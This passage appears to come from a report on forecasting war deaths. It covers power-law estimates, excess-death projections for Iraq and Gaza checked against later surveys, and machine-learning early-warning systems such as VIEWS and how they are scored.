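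Using only the recent wars instead of the whole record lowers the median death toll by less than half, but it cuts the chance of another war as deadly as the Second World War by a factor of more than 20. The exponent of 1.93 is estimated from only 14 wars, so its 95% interval is roughly 1.4 to 2.4, which includes Clauset's estimate. Adding Ukraine, at its August 2023 toll, would lower the exponent to about 1.82 and raise the chance of a war passing 70,610 deaths from 12% to 15%. Until there is firmer evidence that wars have become smaller, the middle row is the safer basis for a forecast. The mean is infinite in all three rows.

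The argument that wars are becoming less frequent has also weakened recently. NPR's *Conflicts on rise globally, highest level since WWII, data shows* (2026) reports that Uppsala researchers counted eight conflicts between states in 2025, twice as many as in 2024 and the most since their records began in 1946. Most were too small for the lists above.

Some of the disagreement is about what to measure. Stijn van Weezel's *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) found some evidence that the risk of dying in battle has fallen since 1947. This is compatible with the stable war sizes Clauset reports, because the world's population has grown enormously. Risk per person is the better measure of how dangerous an era is to live in, but using it to forecast the toll of a particular war means scaling old wars up to today's population. That assumes tolls grow in proportion to population, and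 Clauset sees little evidence that they do. Better military medicine also turns deaths into injuries, so forecast deaths can fall while the number of soldiers needing treatment does not.

### How far a war's length narrows its toll

Longer wars should kill more people, since losses add up. Clauset and colleagues found that a war's length accounts for 45% of the variation in the logarithm of deaths among interstate wars (r² = 0.45) and 30% among civil wars. For all wars together it accounts for only 15%, because civil wars tend to be longer but smaller.

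An r² of 0.45 leaves √(1 − 0.45), or 74%, of the original spread. If a forecaster knew exactly how long an interstate war would last, the upper end of the 80% interval for its battle deaths would be about 45 times the lower end, instead of about 170 times. In practice the gain is smaller, because the forecaster has to estimate the length too. Conversely, knowing the final toll would remove about a quarter of the uncertainty about a war's length.

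A war's duration is only loosely related to its death toll because the rate of killing varies between wars and can change sharply within one. The Ethiopian government's war with the Oromo Liberation Front had killed an estimated 650 people after 25 years, while the Chinese civil war killed more than a million between 1946 and 1949. Clauset and colleagues describe changes within a war by the ratio of one year's battle deaths to the previous year's. A three-year war that kills 5,000 people in its first year will kill 15,000 in all if the rate stays constant, 35,000 if it doubles each year, and 105,000 if it rises tenfold in the second year and stays there.

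Each further year of war carries about a 10% risk that annual deaths will roughly double and a 1% risk that they will rise tenfold or more. Over five years, the chance of at least one doubling is about 41%. Forecasts that extended the early loss rate were off by only a factor of 1.5 in Iraq and Ukraine, but the risk of escalation suggests that such forecasts will sometimes be badly wrong. Civil wars that kill more than about 500 people a year tend to become less intense, whereas interstate wars of any size show no such tendency.

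The evidence for interstate wars is thinner because it comes from 97 year-to-year changes in 18 wars. To simulate these wars, Clauset and colleagues took the pattern of first-year deaths in civil wars and multiplied it by 20. The simulated wars matched the historical range of tolls fairly well, and matched it better when the researchers also made escalation faster. Simulations without escalation produced too few large wars. The results show that escalation could produce the power law but do not prove that it does, because several versions of the model fit about equally well. Clauset and colleagues call escalation "a plausible mechanism" in the version published in *Science Advances* in August 2026.

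A war's length is most useful for ruling out extreme death tolls. Very few interstate wars have been both short and extremely deadly, so a forecaster who is confident that a war will be short can give the highest tolls a low probability. If the war then lasts much longer than expected, the death forecast will be too low as well, as probably happened with the US estimate for Ukraine.

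## Forecasting civilian and indirect deaths

The power-law odds from the Correlates of War list cover only combatant deaths. Relief agencies also have to plan for civilian and indirect deaths when a war is under way or about to start. Health researchers who forecast these deaths usually call their results projections, because each figure holds only if the war follows an assumed course.

### How researchers build a projection

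Researchers choose a period, often three or six months, and a few scenarios, such as a ceasefire, unchanged fighting and escalation. For each scenario, they estimate how many people would die of each cause, subtract the number expected in peacetime, and add up the differences to get the excess deaths.

Researchers usually estimate future injury deaths by extending a recent death rate. *Crisis in Gaza* (Igusa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) projected injury deaths in Rafah, in southern Gaza, for the 90 days from 20 May 2024. Israel had ordered civilians to leave eastern Rafah on 6 May, and the researchers assumed that events would resemble those in Khan Younis, where a similar operation had begun in December 2023. They took ACLED's daily deaths for Khan Younis, starting two weeks after its evacuation order, and used machine learning to estimate deaths in events with no clear count. They then scaled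 the result to match the Gaza Ministry of Health's totals and adjusted for the two areas' different populations.

Finally, Igusa and colleagues added deaths that the ministry had missed. The UN agency for Palestinian refugees, UNRWA, kept accurate records of deaths among its 13,000 staff in Gaza, who were dying at a higher rate than the ministry reported for the whole population. Igusa and colleagues divided the ministry's rate by the staff rate and treated the result as the share of deaths that the ministry was counting. If the ministry's rate had been 80% of the staff rate, for example, they would have divided its count by 0.8. Their final projection was 3,509 deaths, with a 95% interval of 3,143 to 3,946.

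Forecasting deaths from chronic disease requires a different model. *Modelling excess mortality from non-communicable diseases during wartime* starts from the pre-war numbers of Gaza patients with certain cancers, heart disease, type 1 diabetes or kidney failure, and simulates how many would die depending on whether they were still being treated. It projected 2,480 excess deaths between February and August 2024 if the fighting continued as before, and 1,680 even with a ceasefire, because hospitals would take months to recover. Deaths from infectious disease are harder to forecast because an epidemic may or may not break out, so researchers often give one total with epidemics and another without.

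Hunger kills partly by making infections more dangerous, so projections have to link food supplies to malnutrition and malnutrition to deaths. Another approach is to estimate statistically how death rates vary with food prices, vaccination, displacement and the presence of aid agencies. *Mortality among populations affected by armed conflict in northeast Nigeria* used such a model to estimate past deaths. The researchers ran the model under actual conditions and under those that might have existed without the crisis, and counted the difference as excess deaths. They also tried best and worst cases for the conditions without the crisis, since nobody can observe these.

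All of this takes data and time. The shortcut is to count or forecast the direct deaths and multiply.

### The four-to-one ratio

The most common multiplier is four indirect deaths for each direct one. It comes from a 2008 review of armed violence worldwide, which found that indirect deaths had been between three and 15 times direct deaths in most conflicts with good data since the early 1990s. The review suggested four as a reasonable average and used it to estimate at least 200,000 indirect deaths a year worldwide from 2004 to 2007. It warned that the ratio depends on a country's level of development before the war, the length and intensity of the fighting, and access to health care and aid. Researchers had quoted an older ratio, nine to one, for at least a decade before *Armed conflict as a public health problem* (2002) questioned its origin.

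Several wars fall far outside the range of three to 15.

| War | Indirect deaths per direct death | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Kosovo, 1998–99 | 0.02 | Record of individual victims |
| Iraq, 2003–06 | 0.09 | Household survey |
| Gaza, October 2023 to January 2025 | 0.11 | Household survey |
| Yemen, 2015–19 | 0.49 | Surveys and ACLED data |
| Afghanistan, 2001–02 | Up to 4 | Newspaper investigation |

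The Gaza figure comes from *Violent and non-violent death tolls for the Gaza conflict* (Spagat, Pedersen and colleagues, 2026), which also reports the figures for Kosovo and Yemen. Interviewers visited 2,000 households around the new year of 2025 and asked what had happened to each of the 9,729 people who had lived there before the war. The researchers estimated 75,200 violent deaths and 16,300 non-violent deaths. Of the non-violent deaths, 7,716 would have been expected in peacetime, which leaves 8,540 indirect deaths, with a 95% interval of 4,540 to 12,500.

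Non-violent deaths in Gaza more than doubled, but the ratio was low because violence killed 3.4% of the population in 15 months. For the ratio to reach four, hunger and disease would have had to kill another 300,000 people, or 13% of the population, in that time. Very high death rates in small groups have little effect on the ratio. About 40% of Gaza's dialysis patients died or left, but there were only 1,000 to 2,000 of them before the war, so this adds at most 800 deaths.

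Missed direct deaths can also inflate the ratio of indirect to direct deaths. Suppose a war causes 100 excess deaths and monitors record 20 of them as direct, which gives a ratio of four. If ten of the other 80 were shootings that nobody recorded, the true ratio is 70 to 30, or 2.3. Researchers most often look for indirect deaths in poor countries with weak health systems, where violence is often poorly recorded too, so the published ratios probably overstate the figure for a typical war.

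*Counting the dead in Gaza* (Khatib, McKee and Yusuf, July 2024) applied the four-to-one ratio to the roughly 37,400 deaths recorded by then and suggested that the war might eventually cause 186,000 deaths or more. A reply in the same journal, *Concerns regarding Gaza mortality estimates* (2024), objected that such projections should be "seriously and soundly based". Spagat and colleagues call the ratio incompatible with their data. They are right about the first 15 months, but the projection also included deaths in the years after the fighting, which no survey could have counted yet.

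Their forecast of total deaths could prove more accurate than their ratio of indirect to violent deaths. *Fragmented geographies and trauma pathways in the Middle East* (2026) reports that the ministry had recorded more than 72,200 deaths by 16 March 2026. If the ministry was still missing about a third of violent deaths, the true number was around 110,000. About 75,000 indirect deaths would then bring the total to 186,000, with a ratio of about 0.7.

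### Iraq: the pre-war estimates

Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the United Nations prepared for a humanitarian disaster there. *Likely Humanitarian Scenarios* (2002), a confidential UN planning paper, used World Health Organization estimates that 100,000 people might need treatment for direct injuries and 400,000 for indirect ones, according to the Campaign Against Sanctions on Iraq, which published it. The paper did not estimate deaths. In the UN's "medium impact" scenario, a war of two to three months involving ground troops, 1.45 million people would try to reach neighbouring countries, 900,000 would be newly displaced inside Iraq and 4.9 million would need emergency food, according to ReliefWeb, the UN's humanitarian information service.

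Very few Iraqis crossed a border during the invasion, and camps prepared in Jordan stood mostly empty. The forecast was wrong because Baghdad fell in three weeks, without the long siege and the collapse of water and power supplies that planners feared. But by 2007 the UN refugee agency counted about 2 million Iraqi refugees abroad, some of whom had left before the war, and a similar number displaced at home. The main cause was sectarian fighting that the medium scenario did not cover.

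Medact, a British organisation of health professionals, forecast in *Collateral Damage* (2002) that 48,000 to over 260,000 people on all sides could die during the war and the following three months. A civil war could kill another 20,000, and later effects on health up to 200,000, according to *Two new reports conclude that the health costs of war are unaffordable*. Medact's *Continuing Collateral Damage* (2003) estimated that between 21,700 and 55,000 people had died from 20 March to 20 October 2003.

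The two ranges barely overlap, although the second covers a longer period than the forecast did. The forecast's geometric midpoint, about 112,000, was 3.2 times that of the later estimate, about 35,000. Medact nonetheless writes that many of the report's predictions "became reality". Part of the error came from using the 1991 Gulf War as a reference class. Green (2002), in *IRAQ*, says the researchers attributed 205,000 casualties to that war, which included weeks of bombing before the ground attack and a large uprising afterwards.

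### Iraq: two surveys, two death tolls

Medact's forecast of 20,000 deaths in a civil war was far too low, but the size of the error depends on which survey is right. In 2006 the *Lancet*, a medical journal, published a survey of 1,849 households by researchers from Johns Hopkins University and Iraq. In the survey, the death rate rose from 5.5 per 1,000 people a year before the invasion to 13.2 afterwards. *The Human Cost of the War in Iraq* applied this difference to the whole population over 40 months and estimated 654,965 excess deaths, 601,027 of them violent.

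In January 2008 the World Health Organization published the Iraq Family Health Survey, whose interviewers visited more than 9,000 households. It estimated 151,000 violent deaths over almost the same period, a quarter of the earlier figure. The 95% intervals were 426,000 to 794,000 for the first survey and 104,000 to 223,000 for the second. Because these intervals don't overlap, chance differences between the samples cannot plausibly explain the gap, and at least one survey had a systematic error.

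Critics of the 2006 survey argued that its interviewers had sampled too many homes near main streets, where attacks were more common. Critics of the later survey pointed out that its interviewers worked for the Iraqi government, which might have discouraged families from reporting killings, and that they could not reach about a tenth of the chosen areas because of the danger. The later survey's researchers estimated deaths in those areas from other data and adjusted the total upward for under-reporting. Later work comparing household surveys, surveys of siblings and casualty records found that the high-quality sources agreed closely, which favours the lower figure.

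Medact's worst case for the invasion and a civil war together was 280,000 deaths. That is less than half the violent deaths estimated by the 2006 survey and almost twice those estimated by the 2008 survey, so the forecast was either much too low or much too high, depending on the survey. Medact more clearly underestimated deaths from the civil war alone. Even if the invasion and its first months killed 55,000 people, the 2008 survey's total leaves 96,000 violent deaths for the rest of the period, nearly five times Medact's figure for the civil war.

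Excess deaths are also difficult to estimate because the peacetime baseline is hard to establish. Sanctions had damaged Iraq's health services throughout the 1990s, and Daponte argues that it can be impossible to separate deaths caused by the war from other deaths. Forecasts of later deaths from ill health, such as Medact's 200,000, therefore cannot be checked against an agreed figure.

### How researchers count deaths in Gaza

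Researchers counting Gaza's dead have had better luck, since different methods have given similar answers. Jamaluddine, Abukmail and colleagues (2025), in *Traumatic injury mortality in the Gaza Strip*, used capture–recapture, which infers the number of missing deaths from the overlap between lists. With two lists, the estimate is:

N = (n₁ × n₂) / m

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of names on each list and m is the number on both. If one list has 600 names, the other has 400, and 240 names appear on both, the estimated total is 1,000. The lists together contain 760 different names, so an estimated 240 deaths are on neither. The formula assumes that being on one list doesn't make a death more or less likely to be on the other. If families who report a death to a hospital are also more likely to report it online, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low. Jamaluddine and colleagues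 used three lists (hospital records, a ministry online survey and obituaries on social media), which let them model some of this dependence.

They estimated 64,260 injury deaths by 30 June 2024, with a 95% interval of 55,298 to 78,525. The ministry had reported 37,877, or 41% fewer. Other plausible models of the same lists widened the range to 47,457 to 88,332. The household survey by Spagat and colleagues, which did not use the ministry's data, found the ministry's count 35% too low by January 2025. Max Planck Society's *Gaza* reports a third estimate, of 78,318 people killed by the end of 2024, 4% above the survey's figure.

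The estimates don't fit together perfectly. The survey estimate for early January 2025 is about 10,900 higher than the capture–recapture estimate for the end of June 2024, while the ministry's count rose by 11,200 over the same months. If all these figures were right, the ministry would have missed no deaths in those six months after missing two in every five before. More likely, the first estimate is somewhat high, the second is somewhat low, or the ministry was catching up on old deaths. Sources also differ on the ministry's total up to early January. Spagat and colleagues give 49,090, and the German broadcaster DW gives 45,650.

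The survey may have undercounted deaths because it could not include families in which everyone had died, and its interviewers could not enter northern Gaza, Gaza City or Rafah, though they did interview people displaced from those places. Higher death rates among people who stayed there could raise the estimates by 7% to 27%. The researchers also counted an estimated 12,200 missing people as alive. However, one of the ten interview teams recorded 100 of the 393 violent deaths in the sample, and leaving out its data lowers the estimate to 64,100.

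### Testing the Gaza projections

In February 2024, researchers at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine (LSHTM) and Johns Hopkins projected excess deaths in Gaza from 7 February to 6 August. LSHTM's *Report projects excess deaths due to Gaza crisis* (2024) stresses that the projections "are not predictions". They can still be compared with what happened.

The ministry's count of deaths rose by 11,945, from 27,708 by 7 February (Reuters, *Gaza health ministry*, 2024) to 39,653 by 5 August (WHO, 2024). Correcting this increase for the undercount found by the survey or by capture–recapture gives 18,000 to 20,000 injury deaths. Spreading the survey's indirect deaths evenly over the war adds about 3,400, for a total of roughly 23,000.

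| Scenario | Projected deaths without epidemics | Projected deaths with epidemics | Projection without epidemics ÷ likely outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceasefire | 6,550 | 11,580 | 0.3 |
| Status quo | 58,260 | 66,720 | 2.5 |
| Escalation | 74,290 | 85,750 | 3.2 |

No ceasefire took place in those six months, so a reader choosing a scenario in August would have picked the status quo, whose projection was 2.5 times too high. Undercounting cannot explain the full difference. For the projection to be right, the ministry would have had to miss nearly four out of five injury deaths, about twice the share that either method found.

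Most of the error came from the "status quo" scenario, which assumed that people would go on dying at the early pace. The ministry recorded about 225 deaths a day up to 7 February and 66 a day afterwards, less than a third as many. If the earlier rate had continued for six months, the ministry would have recorded about 41,000 more deaths, or 63,000 to 70,000 after correcting for the undercount. The researchers' calculation was therefore reasonable, even slightly low, for the scenario they described.

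The disease models seem to have done better. The chronic-disease researchers estimated 1,489 excess deaths before February and 2,480 from then until August in the status quo scenario, or about 4,000 in ten months. The survey's rate implies about 5,700 indirect deaths from all causes over the same period, and the difference of about 1,700 is a plausible number for infections, hunger and other illnesses. The UN (2024) reported that tests had found poliovirus in environmental samples from two areas by August, but the survey's total makes an epidemic that killed thousands unlikely.

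The Rafah projection was probably too high, but it is harder to assess because the ministry did not report deaths by place and the survey asked where people had lived before the war, not where they died. The ministry recorded about 4,700 deaths in all of Gaza between 20 May and 21 August 2024, or perhaps 7,900 after correcting for the undercount. The projected 3,509 deaths would be nearly half of the corrected figure, yet more than 800,000 people had already left Rafah by late May. The top of the projection's interval was only 1.26 times the bottom, too narrow a range to reflect much doubt about whether Rafah would resemble Khan Younis.

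Using aid workers to measure the undercount was also risky. The UNRWA comparison implied that the ministry was counting every injury death in the last week of January 2024, but capture–recapture later found a 41% shortfall up to June. Another aid organisation's staff would have given a very different result. Epicentre/MSF (2025) surveyed 436 households of Médecins Sans Frontières employees and found 0.41 deaths per 10,000 people a day, compared with 1.1 in the representative survey.

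### From hunger to deaths

Governments and aid agencies grade hunger with the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), in which Phase 5 means an extreme lack of food. OCHA's *Reported impact snapshot* (2024) gives the IPC projection that 495,000 people in Gaza would be in Phase 5 from May to September 2024. IPC analysts later put the number for September and October at about 133,000, roughly a quarter of the projection. Food deliveries had increased over the summer, so this error too came mainly from the assumed scenario.

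Converting such numbers into death estimates adds a second source of error. Under the IPC's rules, an area is in famine only if at least two people per 10,000 die each day from hunger or its interaction with disease. At that rate, about 15,100 of 495,000 people would die over the 153 days of the projection. The survey's average rate implies about 2,900 indirect deaths from all causes over the same length of time. In October 2024 a group of US health workers who had volunteered in Gaza used IPC death rates in this way to claim that 62,413 people had already starved. Spagat and colleagues found that this figure was also incompatible with their data.

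This error came from the model, because a household can run out of food and be in Phase 5 long before its members die at the rate that defines a famine. The survey probably missed some hunger deaths in northern Gaza, where aid was most restricted, but its upper limit of 12,500 indirect deaths in 15 months is still a fifth of the health workers' figure. Conditions then worsened, and the IPC confirmed famine in Gaza City in August 2025, seven months after the survey ended. The ratio of indirect to direct deaths has probably risen since.

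## Machine-learning forecasts of monthly deaths

Early-warning systems forecast deaths every month for every country, including those at peace, without anyone choosing scenarios. The researchers who projected deaths in Gaza studied a single war and had to choose scenarios for it. The best-known public early-warning system is VIEWS, the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System, which the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University run together. Each month it issues forecasts for up to three years ahead. According to *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2025), governments and the UN use such forecasts to try to prevent escalation or, more realistically, to prepare for its effects.

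### How VIEWS turns past deaths into a forecast

VIEWS forecasts deaths for whole countries and for map cells measuring half a degree of latitude by half a degree of longitude, about 55 km on each side at the equator. In the tests described here, the cell forecasts covered only Africa and the Middle East, which together have 13,110 cells. The system's target is UCDP's best estimate of deaths in conflicts that involve at least one government.

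For each country or cell, researchers collect data on past deaths there and nearby, and on population, the economy, political institutions, geography and climate. They train several machine-learning models on data going back to 1990 and combine the results into an ensemble. Some outside teams add news; one used 15 topics that a computer had extracted from a large collection of articles.

Most of the accuracy of these forecasts comes from data on past deaths. *The Currents of Conflict* (2025) reports the average precision of VIEWS models with different inputs. This score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well a model ranks places that will have conflict deaths above places that won't. A minimal model scored 0.049. Adding conflict history raised the score to 0.225, and using every group of inputs raised it only to 0.245. The ensemble scored 0.277. Conflicts tend to recur in the same places,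 while national income and ethnic composition change too slowly to distinguish one month from the next.

Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues (2025), in *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees*, describe a model of this kind. One part estimates the chance that anyone will die in a given cell in a given month. Another, trained only on months with deaths, estimates how many people would die if anyone did. The forecast consists of 1,000 possible outcomes. If the chance of any deaths is 3%, the researchers draw 30 outcomes from the second part and set the other 970 to zero. They train separate models for each month of the forecast year.

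### Why a forecast of zero is hard to beat

About 87% of country-months and 99% of cell-months have no recorded deaths in these conflicts, so always forecasting zero would usually be right but would never warn of deaths.

Scoring whole distributions helps less than one might expect. Suppose a quiet country has a 1% chance of an attack that kills 120 people next month, and otherwise nobody will die. One forecaster states exactly these odds and another forecasts zero with certainty. Under the CRPS, which grades a whole distribution against the outcome, the expected error is 1.188 for the first forecaster and 1.2 for the second. The correct warning scores only 1% better than no warning. In general, if a month brings A deaths with probability p and none otherwise, the expected scores are:

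correct odds: p × (1 − p) × A

certain zero: p × A

The correct forecast scores better by the fraction p, so its advantage shrinks as violence becomes rarer. Forecasts with similar CRPS values can therefore differ greatly in usefulness.

A single expected number of deaths is not enough because, as Hegre and colleagues point out, forecasts with the same mean can describe very different risks. A 1% chance of 120 deaths and a 60% chance of two deaths both have a mean of 1.2 deaths, but an aid agency would prepare very differently for them.

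### The first competition: forecasting changes

The first VIEWS competition drew 15 international teams, according to *Lessons from an escalation prediction competition* (2022). The organisers asked them to forecast changes in the number of deaths, because a model can predict the number itself fairly well by assuming that a war will continue. The teams submitted forecasts by September 2020 for October 2020 to March 2021, and others for 2017 to 2019.

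The organisers have described the results in two rather different ways. Vesco, Colaresi and Hegre (2022), in *The Results of a Prediction Competition*, wrote that models could predict changes better than a baseline, and that an ensemble of all the entries did significantly better than the average entry. Hegre and colleagues later wrote that a "no-change" forecast beat most of the models on common measures, and that even very sophisticated models still failed to predict outbreaks in previously peaceful places.

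Both accounts can be true, because a combined forecast can easily beat the average entry. Under squared error, the average of several forecasts never has a larger error than its members have on average. If two models forecast changes of 0 and +20 deaths and the true change is +30, their squared errors are 900 and 100, or 500 on average, while the combined forecast of +10 has an error of 400. The combined forecast would have the smaller error even if neither model had any skill. Comparison with a forecast of "no change" is more informative, and most entries failed to beat that forecast.

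### The 2023/24 challenge: forecasting whole distributions

For the next round, 13 teams submitted 24 entries, each giving a range of possible death tolls with probabilities. They had data up to April 2024 and forecast every month from July 2024 to June 2025. They also made forecasts for each year from 2018 to 2023, using only data up to the previous October.

The organisers compared the entries with simple benchmarks, including one they call "conflictology". It treats the death counts from a country's last 12 months as equally likely outcomes for each month of the coming year. If a country had nine months without deaths and three with 10, 40 and 200, the forecast for each month is a 75% chance of zero and a one-in-twelve chance of each of the other numbers. The organisers added this benchmark after the challenge began, on the scoring committee's advice, though one team had already built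 an entry on the same idea. Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2024) note in a preprint of the challenge paper that this entry cannot predict any change in trend.

At the country level, conflictology, which bases its forecasts on the previous year's wars, had an average CRPS of 49.4 over 2018 to 2023 (lower is better), compared with 56.8 for forecasting zero deaths everywhere and 158.2 for repeating the last observed month. It scored 60% better than the zero forecast in 2019, when the same wars continued at similar intensity, but 2.5% worse in 2022, the year of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

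The table shows the map-cell scores that Mittermaier and colleagues report for their main model and four benchmarks. One benchmark applies the conflictology idea to a cell together with its neighbours.

| Year | Mittermaier and colleagues' model | Conflictology, cell and neighbours | Zero everywhere | Conflictology, cell only | Last month repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.130 | 0.147 | 0.144 | 0.192 | 0.386 |
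| 2019 | 0.101 | 0.107 | 0.115 | 0.118 | 0.144 |
| 2020 | 0.118 | 0.123 | 0.132 | 0.128 | 0.165 |
| 2021 | 0.925 | 0.928 | 0.940 | 0.930 | 0.970 |
| 2022 | 1.127 | 1.131 | 1.138 | 1.142 | 1.457 |
| 2023 | 0.215 | 0.250 | 0.224 | 0.524 | 9.750 |
| **Average** | **0.436** | **0.448** | **0.449** | **0.506** | **2.145** |

The model beat every benchmark in every year, but on average it was only 2.6% better than the best benchmark and 2.9% better than forecasting zero deaths everywhere. Its margin over the zero forecast was 10% to 12% in 2018 to 2020 and less than 2% in 2021 and 2022.

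We can learn little about any model's skill from those two years, because a single entry in the data dominates the average error in each. Dividing the squared error of the all-zero forecast by its absolute error gives a minimum for the deadliest cell-month, which is about 87,000 deaths in both years. The entries must come mainly from the war in Ethiopia's Tigray region, since Hegre and colleagues attribute nine of the ten largest country-level errors to Ethiopia and Ukraine, and the cells do not cover Ukraine. It is hard to believe that so many people died within one 55 km square in a month. UCDP's coders probably assigned the estimated toll of a long campaign to one place and date, which no forecaster could have predicted.

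The same problem explains the 2023 score of 9.75 for the benchmark that repeats the last observed month. Its forecasts started from October 2022, when one cell had well over 100,000 recorded deaths. The warring sides in Ethiopia signed a peace agreement that November, but the benchmark kept forecasting the same toll every month for a year.

Mittermaier and colleagues used a simulation to argue that the small gaps in CRPS reflect sizeable differences in quality, and the calculation for the 1% risk supports this. When they ranked the models country by country, the benchmarks did better in peaceful countries, where a forecast of zero earns a perfect score, but the team's models clearly did better in countries and years with some violence.

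The live forecasts are the better test, because nobody knew the outcomes when the teams submitted them. In February 2025, partway through the forecast year, PRIO reported that the conflictology benchmark was leading at both the country and the cell level. At the country level, the closest entries were a Markov model, which estimates the chances of a country moving between states such as peace and war, and a Bayesian regression by the political scientist Patrick Brandt. At the cell level, Mittermaier and colleagues' models were emerging as the closest. They later ranked first among all the contributions at that level, but that ranking does not show whether they overtook the benchmark. This evidence suggests that a government forecasting next year's deaths in an existing war would lose little accuracy by using the death counts from the last 12 months.

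### Newer models

Several teams have since reported beating VIEWS. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)*, by Iacus, Qi and colleagues (2025), describes a neural network that estimates expected deaths and the chance that monthly deaths will pass a threshold of 25 for a country or one for a cell. They tested it on August 2024 to July 2025, forecasting one to twelve months ahead, and it was consistently more accurate than VIEWS and several standard methods, especially for cells. They too found that slow-moving social and economic data added little to short-range forecasts once the model had data on recent violence.

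Schincariol (2026), in *The geometry of conflict*, takes the pattern of deaths across neighbouring cells over the previous year, finds the most similar patterns in the past, and bases the forecast on what followed them. The matching allows for conflicts that spread faster or over a larger area than the one being forecast. On the border between Kenya and Somalia in the first half of 2023, VIEWS predicted more than seven deaths in each of 19 cells. Schincariol's model predicted this for eight cells, and it happened in seven. VIEWS had in effect smoothed the previous year's pattern of deaths, spreading risk into cells around the real fighting. Schincariol reports that the pattern model was also more accurate overall.

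*Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025) presents HydraNet, a single model that uses only the past pattern of violence in space and time. It had a higher average precision than the 2020 version of VIEWS for all three kinds of violence in the UCDP data, including massacres of civilians. But a no-change forecast remained competitive on the Brier score, as is usual when almost every outcome is zero.

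These tests are encouraging, but the researchers published their forecasts after the events, whereas VIEWS makes its forecasts beforehand. Their results could therefore reflect the second-order overfitting that Ward and colleagues warn about. The models would have to win a live contest like the 2023/24 challenge to show that their advantage is real.

ACLED's Conflict Alert System forecasts the number of violent events, rather than deaths, up to six months ahead, by country and region. For January 2025, ACLED (2025) forecast 13,971 events worldwide. ACLED publishes monthly reports on the system's accuracy, but the results can't be compared with the scores above because an event may kill nobody or hundreds of people.

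### Longer horizons and sudden changes

Recent fighting is a much better guide to violence next month than next year, so forecasts quickly lose accuracy as they look further ahead. HydraNet's average precision dropped from about 0.6 to below 0.25 over its forecast window. The model in *The Currents of Conflict*, which also relies only on past violence, beat the best VIEWS ensemble for the first three months but not after that.

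The models are also better at predicting where people will die than when. In Mittermaier and colleagues' forecasts, the predicted risk for a cell barely changed from month to month, while deaths came in bursts. The largest errors were in places that had been quiet. For one cell in Cameroon, near the Nigerian border, more than 99% of the forecast outcomes were zero deaths, but a significant number of people died.

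The war in Iran shows the same weakness on a larger scale. In December 2025, less than three months before the United States and Israel attacked, VIEWS published its ten highest country forecasts of battle deaths for 2026. ReliefWeb's *AI model warns of deadliest conflict zones in 2026* (2025) lists them, from 28,300 in Ukraine to 1,200 in Burkina Faso. Iran was not among them, so its forecast was at most about 1,200. By July 2026 the war had killed more than 3,400 Iranians, almost three times as many.

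A miss like this does not prove that the model is badly calibrated. If it gave Iran a small chance of a very large war, leaving Iran off the list would have been correct in most years. But a reader who saw only the ten expected values would have had no warning of that risk, which the full probability distribution could have shown.

The forecasts for wars already under way were cautious too. When VIEWS forecast 28,300 deaths in Ukraine for 2026, UCDP had recorded 59,600 there in 2025. If those deaths cover January to October, as they do for Gaza in the same release, the annual pace was about 71,500. If the war could only continue at that pace or end on New Year's Day, a mean forecast of 28,300 would imply just a 40% chance that it continued. PRIO acknowledges that VIEWS tends to "err on the conservative side". UCDP later estimated that the war caused at least 94,700 deaths in 2025, so part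 of any forecast error would come from the low early data.

PRIO describes VIEWS's track record as strong because it correctly identified six of the ten deadliest countries in 2023 and seven of the ten in 2024. PRIO does not say how many of those countries were also on the previous year's list. Copying that list would probably have worked well, because countries such as Ukraine, Sudan and Somalia stay among the deadliest for years.

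The release also covers only conflicts that involve a government. It leaves out one-sided violence and fighting between non-state groups such as Mexican drug cartels. Together, these two categories made up 37% of the deaths in organised violence that Uppsala University counted for 2025. Deaths from one-sided violence had risen more than fivefold in a year. Many of those killings took place in Sudan, where the forecast of 4,300 battle deaths in 2026 gives very little indication of how many civilians were at risk.

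ACLED's *Early warning and fundamentals* (2025) goes further and argues that models "cannot deal with choices" in the present political environment. This is too sweeping for ongoing wars, where even crude extrapolation has some skill. It does fit the start of the Iran war, which depended on a few leaders' decisions that were not reflected in records of past deaths. More data of the same kind probably would not make such decisions predictable.

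### PRIO's forecasts to 2050

VIEWS grew out of earlier work on much longer-range forecasts. In 2011 PRIO researchers published the probability of civil conflict in every country for every year up to 2050. Their model, built in 2009, used poverty, education, population, ethnic composition, past conflicts and conflicts in neighbouring countries. Ten years after making the predictions, Nygård, Hegre and Landsverk (2021), in *Can We Predict Civil War?*, compared them with what had happened up to 2018.

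| Probability that counts as a forecast of war | Wars of 2010–2018 caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| At least 50% | 30% | 0.6% |
| At least 30% | Nearly 70% | 3.5% |

If the false-alarm rates are the shares of peaceful countries wrongly flagged, this is a good result. In a year when 30 of 170 countries were at war, the model at the 30% threshold would flag about 21 of them and about 5 of the 140 peaceful ones, so about four in five flagged countries would be at war. Nygård, Hegre and Landsverk conclude that civil wars can be predicted well enough to help prevent them.

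Much of this success probably came from wars already under way in 2009, or in countries with a long history of fighting. The model estimated the chances of wars both continuing and starting, and the results do not separate the two. Ongoing conflicts also accounted for nearly all the success of Ward and colleagues' newer model.

The PRIO model correctly predicted some changes, including the conflict that began in Burkina Faso in 2015 and the end of the one in Sri Lanka. It missed the wars in Libya and Syria in 2011 because it did not account for political upheavals such as the Arab Spring. It also often identified a country that would have a war but not the year. That may be precise enough for a development bank planning a decade of investment, but a government deciding whether to evacuate its citizens needs to know the timing more closely.

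### Deaths per month are not the length of a war

These systems all forecast how many people will die in each month, not how long a war will last. Estimating an end date from those forecasts can go badly wrong.

Suppose a war kills 1,000 people a month and has a 5% chance of ending each month. The chance that it is still going in 12 months is 0.95¹², or about 54%, so the expected number of deaths in that month is about 540. The forecast declines gradually, even though monthly deaths stay at 1,000 until the war ends and then drop to zero. VIEWS forecasts for long wars can also decline because the model accounts for the possibility that the war will end.

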